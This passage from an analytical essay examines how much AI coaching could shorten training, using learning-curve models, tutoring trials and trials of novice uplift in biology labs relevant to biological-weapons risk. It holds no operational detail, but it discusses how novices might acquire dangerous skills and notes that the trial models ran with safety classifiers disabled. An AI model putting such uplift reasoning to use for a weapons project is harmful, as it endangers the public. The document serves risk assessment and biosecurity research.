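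A small effect size can accompany a large saving of time. Kulik, Kulik and Cohen (1980), in *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching*, pooled 59 evaluations and found that computers raised students' achievement only slightly but substantially reduced teaching time. In the Harvard physics trial, by contrast, tutored students scored much higher, but their median time was 49 minutes, compared with 60 in class. The ratio of those times is only 1.2, which probably understates the saving because the tutored students also learned more.

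### Converting a score into time

To convert an effect size into time, researchers need to know how long the control group would have taken to catch up. For school subjects they can estimate this from national surveys of pupils' progress. A University at Buffalo project used two such surveys, covering kindergarten to grade 12, to express effects in months or years of schooling.

In *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics*, Baird and Pane (2019) convert an example effect of 0.13 SD into 0.22 extra years of learning. If the programme lasted one school year, its pupils learned in that year what would normally take 1.22 years, so the compression factor is 1.22. This assumes that pupils normally gain about 0.59 SD a year. If they normally gained 0.3 SD, the factor would be 1.43. NWEA warns in *Learning during COVID-19* that such results are highly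 sensitive to the benchmark for typical learning, and the claim of "two years of schooling" in Nigeria has the same problem.

The calculation also assumes that people improve at a steady pace. If they slow down as they get better, the control group will need longer to catch up than its average pace suggests, and may never do so without help.

Most practical skills have no national surveys, so researchers would have to test both groups repeatedly until the learners reached the standard. *Twelve Tips for using Learning Curves in Health Professions Education Research* similarly recommends that studies of medical training make the rate of learning their main result where possible, because a single test at the end shows performance at only one point.

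### A model of learning from practice

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, estimated how much students improve with each practice opportunity, which is one attempt at one component of a skill, followed by feedback. They used 27 datasets from tutoring software, educational games and online courses, with 1.3 million observations of nearly 7,000 students in mathematics, science and language.

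After a lecture or some reading, students typically got about 65 percent of their first attempts right. Each practice opportunity then raised their performance by about 0.1 log-odds. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a student who is right 80 percent of the time has odds of 4. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

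A gain of 0.1 log-odds is worth a little over two percentage points to a student at 65 percent, but only about half a point to a student at 95 percent. Dividing the distance between two levels by 0.1 gives the number of opportunities needed:

65% to 80%: (1.39 − 0.62) / 0.1 = about 8

80% to 95%: (2.94 − 1.39) / 0.1 = about 16

80% to 99%: (4.60 − 1.39) / 0.1 = about 32

Koedinger and colleagues' own figure for reaching 80 percent is about seven practice opportunities. They treat 80 percent as mastery, so the other two results extend their model beyond that level.

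Students differed much more in where they started than in how fast they improved. A student a quarter of the way up the range of starting levels needed about 13 opportunities to reach 80 percent, while one three quarters of the way up needed about four. When students are compared the same way by learning rate, the figures are about eight and seven.

The number of practice opportunities also predicted performance better than the passage of time. When Koedinger and colleagues replaced the number of opportunities in their model with the time since a student first met the skill, the time-based version fitted best in only one of the 20 datasets where they could compare them. An apprentice's years in the job may therefore matter less than how often the right kind of task came up.

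However, the software already coached these students to some extent. It corrected errors immediately, explained things on request and set tasks aimed at particular components of the skill. The model doesn't compare these students with people who practised without such help, so we can't calculate a compression factor from it alone.

### Two coaches with the same effect size

The model can still show why one test is not enough. Suppose learners without a coach start at 65 percent and gain 0.1 log-odds per attempt. Coach A explains the task so well that learners start at 80 percent, but they still gain only 0.1 per attempt. Coach B's learners start at 65 percent and gain 0.2 per attempt.

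After eight attempts, the uncoached learners get about 80 percent right, and both coaches' learners get about 90 percent. A trial that tested everyone at this point would find almost the same effect for both coaches. But they would save very different amounts of practice for someone aiming higher:

| Standard | Attempts without a coach | With coach A | With coach B | Compression factor, A | Compression factor, B |
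|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% right | 23 | 16 | 12 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 99% right | 40 | 32 | 20 | 1.2 | 2 |

Coach A's head start saves about eight attempts whatever the standard, so it saves a smaller share of the practice needed as the standard rises. The trials of language-model tutors rarely tested people more than once or twice, so we can't tell from them whether a tutor is more like Coach A or Coach B.

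The table assumes that every attempt takes the same time. A coach that stops to explain each mistake may slow learners down, as the tutor on the NUMI mathematics platform did. A simulator can let them fit more attempts into an hour.

### Doubts about the learning rate

The rate of 0.1 is a rough average, and students learn some topics much faster. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, repeated the analysis with over 15,000 users of MATHia, a mathematics tutor made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. On six topics, students gained 0.16 to 0.48 log-odds per opportunity. At those rates, a student needs two to five attempts to go from 65 to 80 percent, instead of eight.

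A chemistry study, *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, also found small differences in how quickly students learned. Their starting levels varied widely, but their learning curves were nearly parallel. However, Simpson and colleagues found that the model estimated the average starting level poorly on several topics, and they warn against accepting its results without further testing.

The learning rate may also fall as practice continues, which is a more serious problem for long training. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, reanalysed 26 of the original 27 datasets. In the 20 where the comparison was possible, counting only each student's first ten attempts at each skill raised the typical learning rate from 0.088 to 0.126 and, in the typical dataset, more than doubled the estimated spread between students. When they analysed long and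 short runs of practice separately in nine datasets, the average rate was lower in runs of more than ten attempts in all nine, and close to zero in four.

This makes a great difference to the higher standards:

| Gain per attempt (log-odds) | Where the rate comes from | 65% to 80% | 80% to 95% | 80% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.126 | First ten attempts, typical dataset | 6 | 12 | 25 |
| 0.10 | Koedinger and colleagues, rounded | 8 | 16 | 32 |
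| 0.08 | Long runs in a high-school geometry tutor | 10 | 19 | 40 |
| 0.013 | Long runs in an online computing course | 59 | 120 | 247 |

The last row may be too pessimistic. Software often gives extra practice to struggling students, so long runs can include many students who improve slowly. Others may have already mastered the skill and had little left to gain. Lee and colleagues do not claim that any of these rates is correct. The estimate of about eight attempts to reach 80 percent is reasonably well supported for schoolwork, but the estimates for 95 and 99 percent are little more than guesses.

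In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak objects that the model counts what students learned from the lecture as prior knowledge. A student who understands the lecture immediately may start at 75 percent and need three or four attempts, while a classmate who barely follows it may start at 55 percent and need 13. The model gives them nearly the same learning rate, although most people would say the first student learned much faster.

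That is a good objection, and it matters here because explaining a task well is part of a coach's work. Skycak also describes an exceptional pupil who got the top mark in a calculus exam after about 400 problems, while an accelerated class did about 4,000 and averaged 3.6 out of 5. This is one teacher's anecdote, but it suggests that an average learning rate may not apply to the most able learners.

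### Why long procedures need high accuracy

Getting 80 percent of steps right sounds competent, and on a school test it would be. But many technical jobs consist of a long series of steps that must all be right. Suppose that setting up a mail server takes 20 steps and one mistake is enough to stop it working. If the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely, the chance of getting everything right is the chance for one step multiplied by itself 20 times:

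0.80^20 = 0.01

0.95^20 = 0.36

0.99^20 = 0.82

A trainee who gets each step right 80 percent of the time will almost always fail the whole job, and one who gets each step right 95 percent of the time will still fail nearly two times in three. Tutoring trials could therefore show a large gain in test scores among people who were still far from able to do the whole job.

Checking the work changes this a great deal. If the trainee notices every mistake and gets one more try at that step, with the same chance of success, the results look like this:

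| Chance of getting a step right | All 20 right, no second tries | All 20 right, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

A trainee who gets each step right 80 percent of the time, and can retry a step until it is right, would finish after an average of 25 attempts at steps. If the only test came at the end and every failure meant starting again, the same trainee would need an average of 87 attempts at the whole procedure. A quick check after each step can therefore help more than a lot of practice.

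Trainees don't notice every mistake. If the trainee at 80 percent caught only half of them, one retry per step would raise the chance of finishing from 1 percent to 8 percent. Some mistakes also ruin the materials, and a trainee who has misunderstood a step will probably get it wrong again.

Assuming independence can also make the task look harder than it is. If four trainees in five get every step right and the fifth gets every step wrong, the average accuracy is still 80 percent, but 80 percent of the trainees finish the job. The completion rate in real groups is probably somewhere between this and the 1 percent above.

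### When coaching speeds up only part of the training

Even a very good coach may have no effect on some of the time an apprenticeship takes. Trainees wait for equipment, watch slow processes finish and build up strength or a steady hand. If coaching speeds up a share *f* of the training by a factor of *s*, the new total is:

T' = T(1 − f) + Tf/s

*T* is the original training time and *T'* is the new one. Computer engineers use the same calculation, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole program.

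The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any trial. They assume 1,000 hours of training and coaching that makes the affected part three times as fast:

| Share of training that coaching speeds up | New total | Compression factor | Limit if that part took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 733 hours | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 400 hours | 2.5 | 10 |

When coaching affects only 40 percent of the training, even a perfect coach leaves 600 hours of it. Coaching some of those hours would then save more time than improving the coach further. The trials don't give good estimates of *f* or *s* for a whole apprenticeship, because they usually tested a short course or one part of a job.

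### The headline ratios again

The Navy's Digital Tutor course lasted 16 weeks and the classroom course lasted 35, a ratio of about 2.2. This ratio only approximates the compression factor, because the two groups finished at different standards. The tutored recruits finished far better at finding faults, so they had probably passed the classroom group's final level before the 16 weeks were over. The factor for fault-finding alone may therefore be higher than 2.2.

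The time saved may be lower for the whole course. In *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise*, Fletcher and Casebeer (2014) cite a Navy review which found that the tutor covered fewer of the official learning objectives than the classroom course, though in greater depth. Nobody measured how long the tutor would have needed to cover the rest. The 12 tested recruits were also probably stronger than their classmates, although Fletcher and Casebeer describe them as a random sample.

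Some of the saving may have come from better course design rather than coaching. FedScoop's *Defense Digital Service redesigns Army Cyber Command training* credits a rethought and condensed curriculum, not a software tutor, with cutting an Army course for cyber specialists from six months to 12 weeks, a ratio of about two. The first ten graduates reportedly performed as well as people from the longer course, but this was a tiny pilot.

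Sherlock, the Air Force's tutor for electronics faults, is said to save much more time, with 25 hours of practice replacing four years of work. Four years of work is about 8,000 hours, so the ratio would be 320. But the claim covers only rare, difficult faults, and their rarity could explain most of the ratio. Sherlock set 34 problems. A technician who dealt with eight or nine such faults a year would need four years on the job to see as many. The ratio would then be 320 even if a simulated fault taught no more than a real one.

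Sherlock did not shorten the whole apprenticeship by nearly that much. Suppose, again for illustration, that learning to handle rare faults takes a tenth of those 8,000 hours. Making that part 320 times as fast would still leave about 7,200 hours, an overall compression factor of 1.1.

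## How closely does learning a dangerous skill resemble the trials?

Sherlock's trainees practised on software that drew on years of research into their job. Someone learning a dangerous skill alone has no comparable software. The trials apply to this person only to the extent that the conditions that helped the trainees would still hold. More of those conditions hold for computer work than for laboratory work, although this is an inference, because the tutoring trials taught harmless subjects. Two trials have tested whether ordinary chatbots, rather than designed tutors, help novices in real laboratories, and found modest help at most.

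### The conditions behind the successful trials

Six conditions recur in the trials where coaching worked. The last two columns give a judgment on whether each would hold for someone learning a dangerous skill without supervision.

| Condition | Alone, on a computer | Alone, at a bench |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody already knew the answers | Often, for established techniques | Partly, because methods need adapting to the place |
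| Feedback came quickly and clearly | Usually | Often slow and ambiguous |
| Learners could fail safely and try again | In practice sessions, but perhaps not in real use | Limited by supplies, time and danger |
| The coach could observe the work | Mostly | Only what the learner photographs or describes |
| Learners kept going | Depends on the person | Depends on the person |
| People helped | Probably not | Probably not |

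Known answers help the coach as much as the learner. Harvard's physics tutor had the correct solutions in advance, and the Digital Tutor's developers knew the cause of every fault they set. A learner at a lab bench may have a published method, but it fits the original lab's equipment, supplies and staff. Once the learner has to change the method, neither learner nor coach has a known answer to work from.

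AI systems have trouble with decisions of this kind. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of working laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence each laboratory had at the time, and asked what to do next. The best agent met 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratories actually decided. The score may be a little harsh, because a laboratory's own decision isn't always the best one. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An experienced colleague could supply such a hint, but a novice would not know what to say.

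Feedback differs even more between the two settings. A faulty program usually fails at once, but a bench experiment can take days to fail, and it may still be unclear which step went wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes ordinary laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. The problem is worst in long procedures because unnoticed mistakes add up.

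A medical student who caused heavy bleeding on the brain-surgery simulator could start again five minutes later. In laboratory work, each attempt uses up supplies, and a mistake in dangerous work can injure the person who makes it. Computer work allows far more repetition, because a learner can reset a practice machine in minutes, but a failed attempt on somebody else's defended system may raise an alarm and prevent another try. That system would also differ from the practice machine, and the Sherlock technicians lost some of their advantage when they moved to a different system.

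Olvera argues that delicate laboratory work relies on muscle memory and sense memory that people acquire from a mentor. Software can record what a learner types and what the computer returns, but not what the learner's hands feel. The surgical coaches worked around this limit with force-measuring instruments, which a home workbench lacks.

Persistence is harder to judge, and an AI tutor does not supply it. Liu and colleagues found that students' participation fell by a similar amount in the full sample and in sections of the same course. A person with a strong private motive may not need the timetables, pay or exams that kept trial participants working. But months of unexplained failures, which are more likely in laboratory work, would test anyone's patience.

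Learners in both settings would usually lack the human support that the trials provided. The Digital Tutor had instructors in the room and the Nigerian pupils had a teacher, while someone hiding their purpose has to be careful about whom they ask for help. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that most covert programmes start with little relevant expertise, then organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that make learning harder.

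Some direct evidence fits the split between computer and bench work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks. The review suggests that AI may help much more with such analysis than with physical laboratory work. The same seems true for professional scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. These comparisons are rough because answering a question correctly is easier than finishing a job, whether on a computer or at a bench.

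### Knowledge that no single person has

Even a coach that met all six conditions would be teaching one person. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* that teaching one person leaves out much of what dangerous projects need.

On this view, individuals, teams and organisations all hold tacit knowledge. Individuals have skills that they built up over years, some of them unconscious. A team that works together develops knowledge that no member fully has, and which tends to vanish when the team splits up. An organisation has habits of reasoning and ways of arranging work that help or hinder its teams and individuals. A complete project also goes through several stages that call for different skills, and success at one stage can be lost at the next. Tests of whether AI helps somebody with the first stage therefore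 do not examine most of the difficulty.

The Soviet plant that took five years to achieve production is the main example. Three of those years went on adapting the method to the new site, even after the weapon's designers had come and closed the gaps in the staff's knowledge. If a perfect coach had removed everything except the adaptation, the compression factor would have been:

5 / 3 = about 1.7

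This is the same limit that applies whenever coaching speeds up only part of the training.

The example has two weaknesses as a guide to AI. First, a good coach might also shorten the adaptation by suggesting which change to try next, although the LabBench results give little reason to expect that from current models. Second, the plant's staff were trying to produce a weapon for a state on an industrial scale, and a small group with a smaller aim might need fewer stages and less coordination. The argument is also much weaker for jobs that one person can do entirely on one computer.

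The barrier is also not fixed. Revill and Jefferson concluded that information and communications technology had partly eroded some aspects of the tacit knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Video is an obvious way for this to happen because it can show a movement that its maker could not describe.

### People who taught themselves

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier than most safety assessments assume. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no scientific training or apprenticeship but learned the technical work behind an attack from online material.

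*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, explains that instructions alone were not enough for this man. He had to choose between alternatives, deal with practical constraints and repeatedly work out why something had gone wrong, all things people are supposed to learn from a master. Persistence and repeated problem-solving took the place of training. Brent and McKelvey consider what he did more complex than the laboratory manipulations that worry biosecurity experts.

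They then try to break "tacit knowledge" into parts. They define it as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily put into words, so it stops being tacit once someone does. They draw a list of "elements of success" for technical projects from their cases and argue that a language model can describe these elements. They talked with three models from 2024, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person.

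The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without a teacher. It can't show how often, because people who try and give up rarely leave a record. He also worked in a different field, so the case's relevance depends on Brent and McKelvey's comparison of difficulty. The conversations with models are even weaker evidence, because two people who understood the subject assessed the text and no novice had to act on it.

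The case also complicates claims about AI in particular, since this man succeeded without it. If someone that persistent can learn from web pages, a chatbot may help him little and be more useful to people who would otherwise give up. Uplift would then come mostly from more people finishing.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this approach removes the problem by definition. Some tacit knowledge is advice that nobody has written down, and a model could supply it. But even perfect instructions do not give the reader laboratory skill or the judgement to adapt them. The RAND argument works well for one of Collins's five kinds of tacit knowledge, mismatched salience, where an expert could explain something but doesn't think to, but it works badly for abilities that people exercise without knowing how. The two sides disagree about how much of the necessary knowledge is of each kind, which can't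 be settled by a definition.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, try to answer it by asking how long each skill takes to learn. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and their estimates draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
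| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they object that people who talk about "tacit knowledge" treat every skill in the table as if it were expert judgement, which is only the last row. They also argue that some of the hardest skills may not be needed to cause harm.

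The table is useful, but it contains opinions rather than measurements. Part of the supporting evidence is that many people learn laboratory work each year. US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, but almost all of those graduates had teachers and demonstrators. The amateurs that Jia and colleagues mention, who work in community laboratories or at home, are better evidence about learning alone, but there are fewer of them and nobody counts those who stop.

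If the table is roughly right, basic techniques take only a few weeks to learn, so a coach who halved that time would save little in absolute terms. Large savings would have to come from the skills in the last two rows. The tutoring trials provide the least evidence about those skills, because their answers are unknown and feedback is slow.

### People who are already partly trained

Both arguments concern how far a novice can get. A third position is that we should worry about people with a degree or a few years in a related job rather than novices, because they have already reached most of the levels in Jia's table and may be missing only one or two things.

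*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Some evidence on coaching fits this view. Sherlock's trainees already knew the job, and one small ultrasound study found a benefit only for experienced users. A partly trained person has also finished much of the slow physical learning that coaching barely affects, so coaching could speed up a larger share of what remains.

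The most relevant recent experiment involved harmless computer work. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave a random selection of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools access to AI for tasks from their occupation. On the tasks that deliberately went beyond the apprenticeship, AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points without reducing the apprentices' immediate understanding of what they had done. Apprentices who knew more about AI generally gained more.

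That effect is large, and it applies to trained people working slightly beyond their training. However, the experiment measured performance with AI assistance, and it had no group of complete beginners, whose scores AI might have raised as much or more. In the Taipei programming trial, the beginners were the ones who gained from better-chosen problems.

On the other hand, far more people lack relevant training than have it, so even a small effect on novices could matter more in total. But a partly trained person needs less help, so models will probably be good enough for that person sooner. If so, waiting for trials to show a large effect on novices would be a poor way to get early warning. In an essay published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, a researcher who co-authored the largest laboratory trial urges others to start piloting studies of experts now.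 The researcher warns that these studies will be hard to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success on new research is harder to define than success on an established protocol.

### Novices in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology, recruited 153 novices around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory during the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

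The tasks used low-risk materials and represented parts of a longer, potentially dangerous process. Participants had goals but no protocols, and had to pick what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked, but nobody gave them technical help. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from decided whether it passed.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
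|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Core: careful handling over several rounds | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Core: production | 18% | 12% |
| Final measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Active Site published the rates for individual tasks. The last row is the main result: four people out of 77 compared with five out of 76. The models therefore made no detectable difference to whether people finished the job.

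With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate difference either. The interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, and they calculate that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore better evidence against a huge effect than against a modest one.

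Several results suggested a modest effect. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the handling task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. That average counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial, so part of the six-day difference comes from more people succeeding, rather than from faster learning.

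Both sides of the dispute about tacit knowledge can find support in these results. The handling task was expected to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet 55 percent of novices managed it with just the internet, which fits Jia's view of basic skills. But about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks in 156 hours, even with a fully equipped laboratory. They also did the tasks separately and didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the stages, which is where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects the worst trouble.

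The few people who completed all three core tasks seem to have been unusual. If success at each task had been independent, only about 2 percent of the AI group and 1 percent of the internet group would have completed all three. The same people tended to succeed repeatedly, partly because participants had to pass the handling task before they could attempt production. The average result for novices is a poor predictor of how people like these would perform, and nine people are too few to study separately.

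An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a result more favorable to AI, but only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave employees with no laboratory experience a harmless three-day task. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a lead at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in four.

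The paper gives totals of four and three after a second attempt. The control figure is puzzling because the paper describes only one further success in that group, which would make two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the final totals partly measure the experts' help.

The pilot used a model that could see and speak, and researchers saw that it often told people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model didn't seem to have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Both faults would be minor if a colleague were in the room to point at the right switch.

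### Bad advice as well as inexperience

Active Site's result does not necessarily show that participants failed for lack of manual skill. METR's essay notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If the advice participants received was as good as that score suggests, their failure would point to a lack of manual skill.

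But the advice was often wrong. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reread the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. They concentrated on the assembly task. Its first step, which required no manual skill, was to pick the right components from a list of 17 and decide how to combine them. Participants could do both on a computer.

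The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Many of them had in fact requested several components, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people who requested anything used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could possibly have succeeded, and 12 did:

12 / 56 = 21%

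12 / 29 = 41%

The hands-on part of this task may have been about half the obstacle it first appeared to be. The higher figure is probably too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who checked the advice carefully enough to choose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models handled badly written questions less well, so the trial is a weaker guide to the present. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then done as well as those 29, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the assembly task, as a rough upper estimate. That is twice the actual number, but most of the group would still have failed, and the production task would still have been left to do.

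The finding also complicates the contrast between computer work and bench work. This step was done on a computer and had a known answer, so it should have suited a coach well, but participants couldn't tell that they had chosen wrongly until after they had done the physical work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that novices can't recognise bad advice seems to have been correct for these models. How much it still matters depends on how often newer models are wrong.

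Experts had expected far more participants to finish the trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good records. The median prediction was that 12 percent would finish with the internet and 27 percent with AI. Virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

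After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of the AI group to finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts before the conversations were analyzed and may have overcorrected. They also said that a trial in which AI raised success from 5 to 25 percent would increase their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. They evidently see novices' laboratory skill as one of several parts of the risk.

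### A chatbot is not a designed tutor

The laboratory trials tested access to a chatbot. Nobody had arranged the tasks into lessons, given the model the correct answers or set it up to check each step before the participant continued. The model had only the information participants gave it, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded an image. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests they needed to see the work done.

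Participants who used the models more did no better at the handling task, so more of the same help probably wouldn't have changed much, but a different kind might have. In the Turkish trial, giving the same model solutions and teaching rules made it far more useful during practice and removed the harm afterwards. In its essay, METR also argues that a trial measures both what a model can do and how well people use it, and that outsiders may take months to build tools that get more out of a model. These trials therefore can't show how much good coaching could help a novice at a lab bench.

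A lone learner may have trouble getting such a tutor, though. Building the Digital Tutor required the cooperation of experts, and experts in a dangerous field have good reason to refuse. Public recordings of the hardest work are also scarce. The general-purpose models in StudentBench came close to expert tutors without such help or recordings, but they taught school mathematics and verbal reasoning, which many books and websites explain.

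The models in Active Site's trial also had their safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, switched off. Someone using a public service would face these filters. If a model refuses to continue halfway through a task, a novice is left worse off than an expert, who can carry on alone. METR's essay urges companies to build such safeguards before a trial shows a large effect, because good ones take months to develop. New models arrive faster than that, and four came out while Active Site's participants were still in the laboratory.
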